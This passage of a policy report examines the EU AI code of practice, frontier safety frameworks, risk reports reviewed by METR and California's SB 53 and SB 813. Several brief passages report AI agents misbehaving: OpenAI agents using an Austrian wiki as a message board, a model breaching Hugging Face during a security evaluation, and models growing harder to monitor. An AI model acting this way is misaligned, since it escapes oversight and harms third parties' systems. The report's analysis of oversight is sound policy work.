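These benefits could attract risky developers more than safe ones. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could owe €3 billion. Suppose a violation would bring a fine of €1 billion and adhering to the code would reduce it by €200 million. A safe developer with a 1 per cent chance of the fine each year would gain an expected €2 million a year, while a risky one with a 10 per cent chance would gain €20 million. Lighter scrutiny is also worth more to a developer that has problems to hide.

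As a partial safeguard, the guidelines let commitments reduce a fine only if the developer has carried them out. A risky developer therefore has to spend money on the code's measures or deceive the AI Office about them. So whether the code attracts risky developers depends on how well the Office checks adherence, much as Fryer's menu depends on the accuracy of the audit.

Adhering to the code does not guarantee compliance either, and it gives developers no legal presumption of conformity. That presumption comes from following *harmonised standards*, the official technical standards that the code stands in for until the EU has them.

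### Who signed and what they said

In July 2025 the Commission confirmed that companies could adhere to only some parts of the code, as MLex's *AI model providers told they can opt out* reports. A company that leaves out a chapter must show in another way that it complies with the corresponding duties.

| Choice, as of September 2026 | Large developers |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI |
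| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Absent from the list | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

Some companies signed with little enthusiasm. Google and Meta were still undecided the day after publication, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. CCIA Europe, a trade group to which both belong, called the code's burden disproportionate. Google then agreed to sign, TechRound reports, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, still worried that the Act and the code would slow AI in Europe. His concerns included departures from existing copyright law and the exposure of trade secrets. Anthropic was more enthusiastic, saying that the code advanced principles of transparency and safety that the company already supported.

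Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI said it supported the safety chapter but considered the copyright chapter overreach and other requirements harmful to innovation.

These statements don't prove why each company acted as it did. A developer that feared scrutiny of its safety practices would be unlikely to say so, and could complain about overreach instead. Google and Meta raised similar objections, yet Google signed and Meta refused, so the objections alone cannot explain who signed.

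### The disappearing signatories

Kroet (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories in August 2025. In April 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 companies that had signed the whole code. By 1 August, the day before enforcement began, the Commission's list had shrunk to 21. The same 21 were on it in September, with xAI shown separately because it had signed a single chapter.

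Eight organisations were no longer listed as signatories: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One company, AI Studio Delta, had joined. None of the eight is a major developer or known for a large general-purpose model.

The Commission gave no reason on its page. The companies may have withdrawn as enforcement approached, or the Commission may have removed companies that had no relevant model. Some may have closed or changed their names. The timing fits either of the first two explanations.

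A company with no general-purpose model could have signed with almost no burden. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that even a "potential future provider" may sign, by emailing a form that a senior executive has completed. A signatory can withdraw at any time. Without a general-purpose model, it has nothing to document, and it may still benefit from being listed beside Google and OpenAI. It is unknown whether any of the eight signed for that reason.

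The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes signatories as signalling their intent to follow the code. Signing takes only an email, which a high-risk developer can easily send too, so it doesn't reveal low risk. Early membership of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme, was also too easy to copy to reveal low risk. Carrying out the code's safety chapter might reveal it, if doing so is much harder for a careless developer of powerful models than for a careful one.

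The right to withdraw matters less here than in the SEC's programme for investment banks, where a bank that left could escape supervision of its parent company. An AI developer that withdraws its signature still has to obey the Act, and the AI Office can still question it, test its models and fine it.

### How much a refusal reveals

An observer can use Bayes' rule to update an earlier estimate of a developer's risk based on the developer's choice. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 of 100 developers are high-risk, and that 90 per cent of the low-risk developers and 60 per cent of the high-risk ones sign the code.

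| | Low-risk | High-risk | Total | Share that is high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 63 | 18 | 81 | 22% |
| Refuse | 7 | 12 | 19 | 63% |
| All developers | 70 | 30 | 100 | 30% |

Before seeing whether a developer signs or refuses, the observer puts the chance that it is high-risk at 30 per cent. A refusal raises this to 63 per cent, because 12 of the 19 developers that refuse are high-risk, while a signature lowers it only to 22 per cent. Refusal moves the estimate further because it is rarer, and the two figures must average 30 per cent when weighted by how many of the 100 developers make each choice.

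Working with odds gives the same answer more quickly. The odds of high risk start at 30 to 70. High-risk developers are four times as likely to refuse as low-risk ones (40 per cent against 10 per cent), so a refusal multiplies the odds by four, to 120 to 70. How informative a refusal is depends only on this ratio, so refusals would be much rarer but just as informative if the rates were 4 per cent and 1 per cent.

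Now suppose that most refusals are about copyright or politics, which have little to do with safety, and that 85 per cent of low-risk developers and 80 per cent of high-risk ones sign. High-risk developers are then only a third more likely to refuse. A refusal raises the probability that a developer is high-risk from 30 to 36 per cent, and a signature lowers it to 29 per cent.

Refusal could even be a sign of low risk, if mainly the safest developers want the freedom to use their own methods. If the figures in the original example were swapped, so that 60 per cent of low-risk and 90 per cent of high-risk developers signed, low-risk developers would be four times as likely as high-risk ones not to sign.

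| Main reason for refusing | Low-risk developers that sign | High-risk developers that sign | Chance of high risk after a signature | Chance of high risk after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something to hide | 90% | 60% | 22% | 63% |
| Copyright or politics | 85% | 80% | 29% | 36% |
| Better methods of its own | 60% | 90% | 39% | 10% |

An observer who thinks these three accounts equally likely should barely change their estimate of a developer's risk when it refuses. Averaged across the accounts, 22 per cent of low-risk developers and 23 per cent of high-risk developers refuse, so a refusal raises the probability that a developer is high-risk from 30 to about 32 per cent. To learn more from a refusal, the observer needs evidence about why developers refuse.

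The calculation also implies that the AI Office would miss most high-risk developers if it inspected only those that refuse to sign. Even if refusals come mainly from developers with something to hide, 18 of the 30 high-risk developers, or 60 per cent, are signatories. If copyright or politics drove most refusals, the office would miss 80 per cent.

Signatories that have no general-purpose model create a further distortion. Suppose 20 such companies, all small, sign alongside the 81 developers in the first example. The share of high-risk companies on the list falls from 22 to 18 per cent, although no developer has become safer. Someone judging a company that trains powerful models should compare it only with other such companies.

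### Reading the real choices

These percentages cannot be estimated for the actual developers, because there is no agreed measure of which ones are high-risk and only one large Western developer has publicly refused to sign. The example therefore shows which facts about developers' choices would matter, not how likely Meta, xAI or any other developer is to be dangerous.

The code has separate chapters, so a developer that objects only to the copyright rules can still sign the safety chapter, as xAI did. Its refusal of the copyright chapter is then weak evidence about its safety, and observers can compare its signature on the safety chapter directly with other developers'.

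The option to sign the safety chapter alone also makes a refusal of that chapter more informative. Suppose, in the copyright-and-politics case, that 10 per cent of developers of each type refuse the code only because of copyright. If they can sign the safety chapter alone, only 5 per cent of low-risk and 10 per cent of high-risk developers still refuse it. A refusal would then raise the probability that a developer is high-risk to 46 per cent, compared with 36 per cent without the option.

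MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) points out that Meta refused to sign after the Commission had clarified that companies could leave out chapters. Copyright alone therefore doesn't fully explain its refusal. But Kaplan's complaint was about the code's legal status and scope, and a company could object to the safety chapter on the same grounds however safe its models were.

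General hostility to European codes does not explain Meta's refusal well either, because in July 2026 the European Commission named Meta as a signatory of a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. Meta may have found that code narrower or more useful, or its attitude may have changed over the year.

Commercial interests may explain why Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the code and Meta refused. The first three sell cloud services and AI to European businesses, which want assurance that their suppliers comply with the law. Meta earns most of its money from advertising on its own services, so a signature may have been worth less to it. This explanation would apply whether a company was safe or dangerous.

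*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. A company might have refused in order to please Washington, or signed because it feared Brussels more.

The Chinese developers' absence is even harder to interpret. A developer missing from the list of signatories has not necessarily refused to sign, and it has no duties under these rules unless it places a model on the EU market. Many Chinese models are also free to download. The Act exempts genuinely open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, so developers of exempt models have less to gain from the transparency chapter. If cautious and reckless Chinese developers all stay out for reasons like these, observers cannot tell them apart by their absence.

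### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models, require a developer to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, have a model withdrawn from the market. An implementing act in force since 10 August 2026 sets out how developers must give access to their models, how the Commission chooses independent experts and how it conducts cases that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

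On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information". Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice and how they monitor a model's use after release.

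The Commission also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. These criteria concern conduct, so a signatory could be chosen as easily as a non-signatory.

Not every developer received a safety request. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites an Agence Europe report that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Signatories had more opportunities for such contact, for example through the taskforce, so signing may have indirectly spared some of them a formal request.

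The available numbers are not enough to test this. Only 21 companies had signed the copyright chapter, so if more than 30 received copyright questions, at least ten of them had not signed it. But non-signatories far outnumber signatories, so almost any group of 30 would include some. The Commission has not named the recipients. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request.

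If a developer does not answer the Commission's questions, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine, Euractiv reports. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request is itself punishable, and Cornelißen adds that incorrect or misleading answers are too. Before ordering a developer to act, the Commission will normally hold a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. A developer that refused the code in 2025 could therefore end up with individual obligations that are harder to leave than the code.

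OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most prominent signatories, soon attracted regulators' attention. In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and the Commission said the company had filed an incident report. Its spokesman would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders could not judge whether OpenAI had met the duty to report without undue delay. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5. The next day the spokesman said the Commission could even recall models.

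Signing the code did not exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from scrutiny. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked both companies for more details of recent incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

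These incidents do not show that signatories are more dangerous than other developers. OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most capable models, which can do more damage when they fail. The two companies may also find or disclose more of their failures. A developer that looks less closely for failures could have fewer publicly known incidents but pose a higher risk.

Verification remains the weak point. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, argues that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers report about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to check claims about computing power and evaluation results and, where necessary, to follow its requests for information with model evaluations, fines and removal from the market. This would be a lot of work for the EU's small evaluation unit.

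Even with a small staff, the AI Office could compare developers across the two regimes, which American nuclear regulators never did for fire risk. It can ask every developer of a systemic-risk model the same few safety questions, whether or not the developer has signed, and check a random sample of the answers. If signatories' answers proved no more accurate than other developers', the Office would have little reason to trust signatories more.

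## Frontier safety frameworks: standards that developers write for themselves

The EU code requires signatories with systemic-risk models to write a safety framework. Some developers had written one before the code existed, and others had promised to at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Three American states have since passed laws requiring large developers to have frameworks. Under all three laws, the developer still writes most of the standard it must meet.

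### From the Seoul pledge to state law

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds above which a severe risk was intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

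Anthropic had published a framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind a few days before the Seoul summit. Signing required little more of these three, so their frameworks are weak evidence that the pledge worked. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in the days before the Paris deadline, which suggests that the pledge had some effect, although xAI's was only a draft. The pledge included no penalty for breaking it, and Mistral and Z.ai still had no public framework in 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

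Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frameworks from developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds, safeguards, use of outside reviewers and internal governance, and the developer must follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, have a similar design.

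All three laws define a catastrophic risk as one where a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The developer decides which model capabilities would create such a risk and what to do about them. Fryc notes that New York, like California, requires developers to explain how they use outside standards but does not require them to adopt any.

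A large developer can therefore no longer choose whether to have a framework, but it can choose how much to promise. Specific promises are easier to enforce than vague ones, which gives developers a reason to be vague. A developer can also divide its promises between documents. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which uses roughly the legal definition of harm, and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy for more extreme risks, such as threats to human existence. A developer with two documents could put modest promises in the legally enforceable one and ambitious promises in the other.

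In principle, a specific promise could signal that a developer is safe, because a careless developer is more likely to break it and pay a penalty. But SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Suppose a careful developer has a 5 per cent chance of breaking a promise each year, a careless one has a 50 per cent chance, and the state catches one breach in five. The promise then costs the careful developer an expected $10,000 a year and the careless one $100,000. A company with revenue of $500 million can easily afford either amount. The promise could therefore signal safety only if breaking it also cost the developer reputation or customers.

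### Five frameworks compared

Most frameworks use *capability thresholds*. When tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must apply stronger safeguards. An outcome standard would instead limit the harm itself or the chance of it. A capability threshold becomes a prescriptive control only if the framework names the safeguard.

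| Developer and framework | Thresholds and controls | Who judges compliance | Effect of recent revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Mostly qualitative capability thresholds, with a numerical one for faster AI research | A Responsible Scaling Officer, with some outside review | Looser: a promise to pause alone became a promise to consider pausing, depending on competitors |
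| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | "High" and "Critical" capability levels, each with required types of safeguard | An internal advisory group that company leaders can overrule | Looser: OpenAI may adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Qualitative capability levels, with earlier warning levels | No clear decision-maker and no audit | Mixed: it covers more risks but no longer has an effective pause commitment |
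| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | Three risk levels, with some numerical tests for cyberattacks and loss of control | The board has no specified power over release | Mixed: it gives more detail but weakens the pause commitment |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Numerical limits on a model's behaviour in tests, not linked to specific safeguards | No named decision-maker or oversight body | Slightly tighter: it replaced a draft |

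The table relies mainly on the evidence that the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers. They gave xAI a low grade, although its limits come closest to an outcome standard. An xAI model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest in fewer than half the cases in an honesty test. These limits are precise but not strict. A model that lied in 49 per cent of cases would pass the honesty test, and the framework doesn't say what xAI must do when a model fails or who can stop a release.

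Developers also disagree about how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI's definition starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while xAI's covers malicious attacks that kill more than 100 people or cost over $1 billion. An attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under the state laws and xAI's framework but would fall short of OpenAI's "severe harm". Two developers that both report a low risk of "severe" or "catastrophic" harm could therefore mean different things.

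OpenAI's framework has already had practical consequences. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* early signs that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. It confirmed this two weeks later in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI placed at this level, and the designation required stronger safeguards. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the new monitoring alone has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent.

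OpenAI began to rewrite its framework just as the Critical threshold was about to apply. OpenAI set that threshold, decided that Astra had crossed it, and can now change what happens as a result, though the new version may be stricter. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers the dispute.

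Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally. Some now make their safeguards depend on what competitors do. Suppose three developers each promise to hold back a dangerous model unless a rival releases a similar one without safeguards. The least careful of them in effect sets the standard for all three, because if it releases such a model, the other two are free to do the same.

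Developers can reasonably defend these clauses. If only the most careful developer stopped, less careful ones would build the most advanced models, and the world might be no safer. But a developer that wants to relax its safeguards can usually find a rival to point to, and it judges for itself whether the rival's safeguards are weaker. An independent body could make that judgment instead.

### Do better frameworks go with better conduct?

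The index's panel of seven experts graded the developers in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. No developer scored above C+ overall. Two of the areas concern conduct more than promises. Risk assessment covers the tests that developers carried out, and current harms covers safety benchmarks, incidents and military use.

| Developer | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
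| Anthropic | B− | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | C− | D+ | D− |
| xAI | D | D− | F |
| Z.ai (no framework) | D− | F | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud (no framework) | D− | F | C− |
| DeepSeek (no framework) | F | F | D− |
| Mistral (no framework) | F | F | F |

Developers with better frameworks generally did better on conduct. The five that have published a framework rank in almost the same order in every column. Converted to grade points, the framework and current-harms grades have a correlation of about 0.7 across all nine developers, where 1 would be a perfect match. The main exceptions are Z.ai and Alibaba, which have no framework of their own but scored better on current harms than Meta and xAI, which have one.

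Specific numbers in a framework do not seem to predict good conduct. xAI's framework has some of the most explicit numerical limits, yet xAI received an F for current harms, partly because people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of children. Anthropic, whose thresholds are mostly qualitative, scored best.

Outside testing of safeguards has produced partly similar results. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI attacked four developers' models under identical conditions, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held while Google's and xAI's failed.

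The correlation does not prove that good frameworks cause good conduct. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have large safety teams, which can both write a detailed framework and run more tests. The panel's grades are also not fully independent, because a reviewer who admired a company's framework may have graded its conduct more generously. With only nine developers, changing a few grades could change the correlation considerably.

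A more basic flaw in a score that counts promises is that a developer can raise it by publishing more of them. Suppose developer A lists ten safeguards and carries out five. Developer B lists four and carries out eight, keeping the other four secret because describing them would help attackers or because a published promise would be legally binding. A scores ten and B scores four, although B has more safeguards in operation.

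The index relies on expert judgment rather than a simple count of promises, but it shares some of this weakness. Five of its ten indicators for information sharing record whether a developer has signed a statement, joined a voluntary scheme or answered a questionnaire, and one of those five covers the Future of Life Institute's own survey. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify most claims, must assume that official reports are truthful and struggles to distinguish a secretive company from an unsafe one.

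### Why openness can look like danger

Suppose a careful developer has 5 serious incidents a year and notices 80 per cent of them, while a careless one has 10 and notices 20 per cent. If both report everything they notice, the careful developer reports 4 incidents and the careless one reports 2. The careless developer looks twice as safe, although it has twice as many incidents. Compulsory reporting would not correct this, because a developer cannot report what it has not noticed.

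In theory, silence should look suspicious only when everyone knows that the silent firm has something to reveal, as in the tax scheme for uncertified polluters. But observers of an AI developer often cannot tell whether it has hidden a problem, has never looked for one or has none.

The law can also discourage developers from looking for problems. American courts often treat compliance with industry standards as a sign of good faith when they consider punitive damages. Fryc describes an exception for manufacturers that met the standards but knew of a remaining risk and neither warned people nor fixed it. This exception would be harder to apply to a developer that never investigated the risk.

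Anthropic has revealed more than most developers and has drawn criticism as a result. It published its second risk report, a 186-page document, in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about its security findings, notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, that it had missed for eleven months.

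The report's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research was more contentious. This matters because one threshold in Anthropic's policy has two conditions, which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
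- Anthropic can plausibly attribute the increase to AI automating the research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions and reports that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

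The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out the most important uncertainty. When an estimate is this close to a threshold, readers interpret "about 2" and "less than 2" very differently. The phrase "not yet" also covers only what Anthropic had observed, while the threshold applies equally to what it expects.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then. In May, METR (2026) had already found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

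METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, went further. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this statement on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

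Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible safety concern, but the information is also commercially valuable, so outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least knew how much they were missing.

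An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had no redactions. It was based only on the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. For the November assessment, METR also saw internal training data and benchmark results and interviewed staff. Counting redactions would make the earlier review look more open, although Anthropic gave METR far more access for the later one.

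OpenAI faces the same problem because it has published accounts of incidents in which its own models misbehaved, including a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. A developer that had not noticed such incidents, or had not disclosed them, would have given the European Commission less to ask about in November.

Openness has drawbacks but also benefits. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing METR's investigation, while urging Congress to subpoena the company (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). He had found the August report moderately reassuring despite some alarming details, provided that Anthropic was not leaving out the worst (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*).

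Bad publicity does not seem to have deterred investors either. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a public statement criticising Anthropic's risk-taking appeared the day before its shares went on sale and now has more than 1,000 signatories. The sale still raised over $81 billion, the most of any initial public offering, though it might have raised more without the statement.

A regulator could reduce the penalty for openness by estimating how many problems each developer misses. Suppose a developer's staff find 20 problems in a model and outside testers, working separately, find 15, of which 10 are on both lists. The staff found two-thirds of the testers' problems, so their 20 are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would be 30. At another developer, the staff find only 6 problems and the testers again find 15, with 2 on both lists. The staff there seem to catch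 about two problems in fifteen, so the model probably has about 45 problems, more than the first developer's model, even though the staff reported fewer.

This method needs testers who have good access and work independently of the staff. If both groups tend to find the same easy problems, the estimated total will be too low. OpenAI has begun to admit outsiders who might do such work. It announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The programme has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

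### Trust, variety and verification

The main argument for self-written frameworks is that regulators do not yet know enough to prescribe good safeguards. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A rule written before AI agents became common might have focused on chatbot output and omitted the actions that agents take. A developer can update its own framework within weeks.

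Variety may also help regulators learn. If a law made every developer use the same monitoring system, a flaw in it would affect them all, and nobody would know whether another system worked better. If developers used five different systems, the regulator could compare them, but the comparison would be informative only if someone tested the systems under the same conditions, because developers also differ in their models, customers and willingness to admit failures. Regulators would still learn little about catastrophes, which are too rare to compare. And if developers are allowed to relax their safeguards to match their rivals, the variety may not last.

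Critics can reply that a developer should not also judge the standard it writes. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment led by Scott Singer, accepts that developers have most of the expertise and should design their own risk management. It argues that in return they should disclose their evidence and government should check it, and it presents SB 53 as a first step towards this. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

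The three laws rely more on documents from developers than on inspections by officials. In California, large developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the attorney general can sue a developer that makes false statements or ignores its own framework.

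New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers and publish annual reports. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Officials in Illinois, as in New York, can check a developer's conduct against its published framework and its incident reports.

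Such powers help most when a developer clearly breaks a promise. They would help less in a dispute like the one over Anthropic's acceleration, where officials would need the underlying evidence and the skill to interpret it. SB 53 gives no agency the right to test a model. The *Trust but Verify* report concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and get enough information about serious incidents.

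SB 53 also allows for a choice between state and federal incident-reporting rules. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead, and breaking them would count as a violation of the state law. A developer that does this must still publish and follow a framework.

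The choice would probably reveal little about risk, because both safe and dangerous developers would want to avoid reporting twice. It could also leave California with less information, since the federal rules do not have to require developers to send their reports to the state. California could prevent this by designating only federal rules under which it receives a copy.

Politicians have begun to propose stronger checks. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California's new proposals include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. A draft federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, would have the government set safety standards and place its own evaluators in the companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside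 safety auditors. A developer that picks and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one, and an auditor has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be hired again.

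## California's SB 813 and opt-in verification

In 2025, California's legislature considered SB 813, which would have let the state license private bodies to check AI developers and left each developer free to decide whether to hire one. To attract volunteers, the bill would have protected verified developers from lawsuits. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 keeps the voluntary checks but drops the protection, which changes who has a reason to volunteer.

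### Ball's proposal

A detailed design for such a scheme comes from Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813. His scheme has five steps:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards, and a developer may apply to any of them for a certificate.
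3. The body audits the developer once a year.
4. While the certificate lasts, nobody can sue the developer for injuries or losses that users cause by misusing its models. The protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The body can withdraw protection from a developer that breaks its standards. The commission audits the bodies in turn, and can revoke the licence of one that ignores violations.

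A pensioner defrauded by a criminal using a certified model could not sue the developer, but she could sue if the model escaped during the developer's own tests and defrauded her without a user's help. Laws on civil rights and consumer protection would still apply in full. Ball also suggests weaker versions, in which the shield would cover only incidents that cause less than, say, $500 million of damage, or courts would merely presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care.

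Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners do not compensate victims of telephone fraud. He adds that only about half the money from liability lawsuits reaches victims, and that inexpert judges and juries would end up writing the first safety standards. The telephone comparison is incomplete because an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help a fraudster, while a phone company can do little to stop a fraudulent call. Ball lists resistance to jailbreaks and monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards that only developers can take primary responsibility for.

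A developer that did not volunteer would stay under ordinary liability law. Ball sees this as a market test in which developers choose the better of the two regimes. But developers would choose the regime that is better for themselves, and a regime can be cheap for a developer because victims bear the cost.

### Competing private regulators

Ball took much of his inspiration from *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026). In that scheme, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI system may approve. It then licenses private regulators that can show they achieve this outcome. Companies must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one. A risky company therefore can't opt out of oversight, but it can still look for the regulator that suits it best.

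An earlier version of the article, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), explains that the private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they meet public goals. The government must therefore be able to measure whether they meet those goals. It could count fraudulent transactions every month, but it could not track AI catastrophes that way, so a private regulator could cut its prices by checking less and the government might not notice for years.

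Competition among private regulators also needs enough customers, and *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the first version of the proposal, warns that two or three developers would be too few to sustain it. If six developers divided their business equally among three regulators, each regulator would have two clients and would lose half its income if one left, compared with 2 per cent if it had 50 equal clients. It would therefore have a strong reason to keep both clients happy.

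The 2020 version also acknowledges that private regulators might help their clients cheat. Its authors hope that rival regulators would expose the cheating to win business. *Both eyes open* (2023), a game-theory study of these markets, raises the possibility that developers might buy start-up regulators outright.

### How SB 813 lost its shield

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. A month later its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a scheme much like Ball's. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the bill's versions and the legislature's analyses.

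| Version | Effect in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, until someone produces evidence that it did not |
| January 2026 | None |
| September 2026 (signed) | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

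The March text went further than Ball's proposal, which would have excluded gross negligence from the protection. It also protected companies that merely used a certified system. Senate Judiciary Committee staff gave the example of a company that puts certified software into its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue either the company or the developer.

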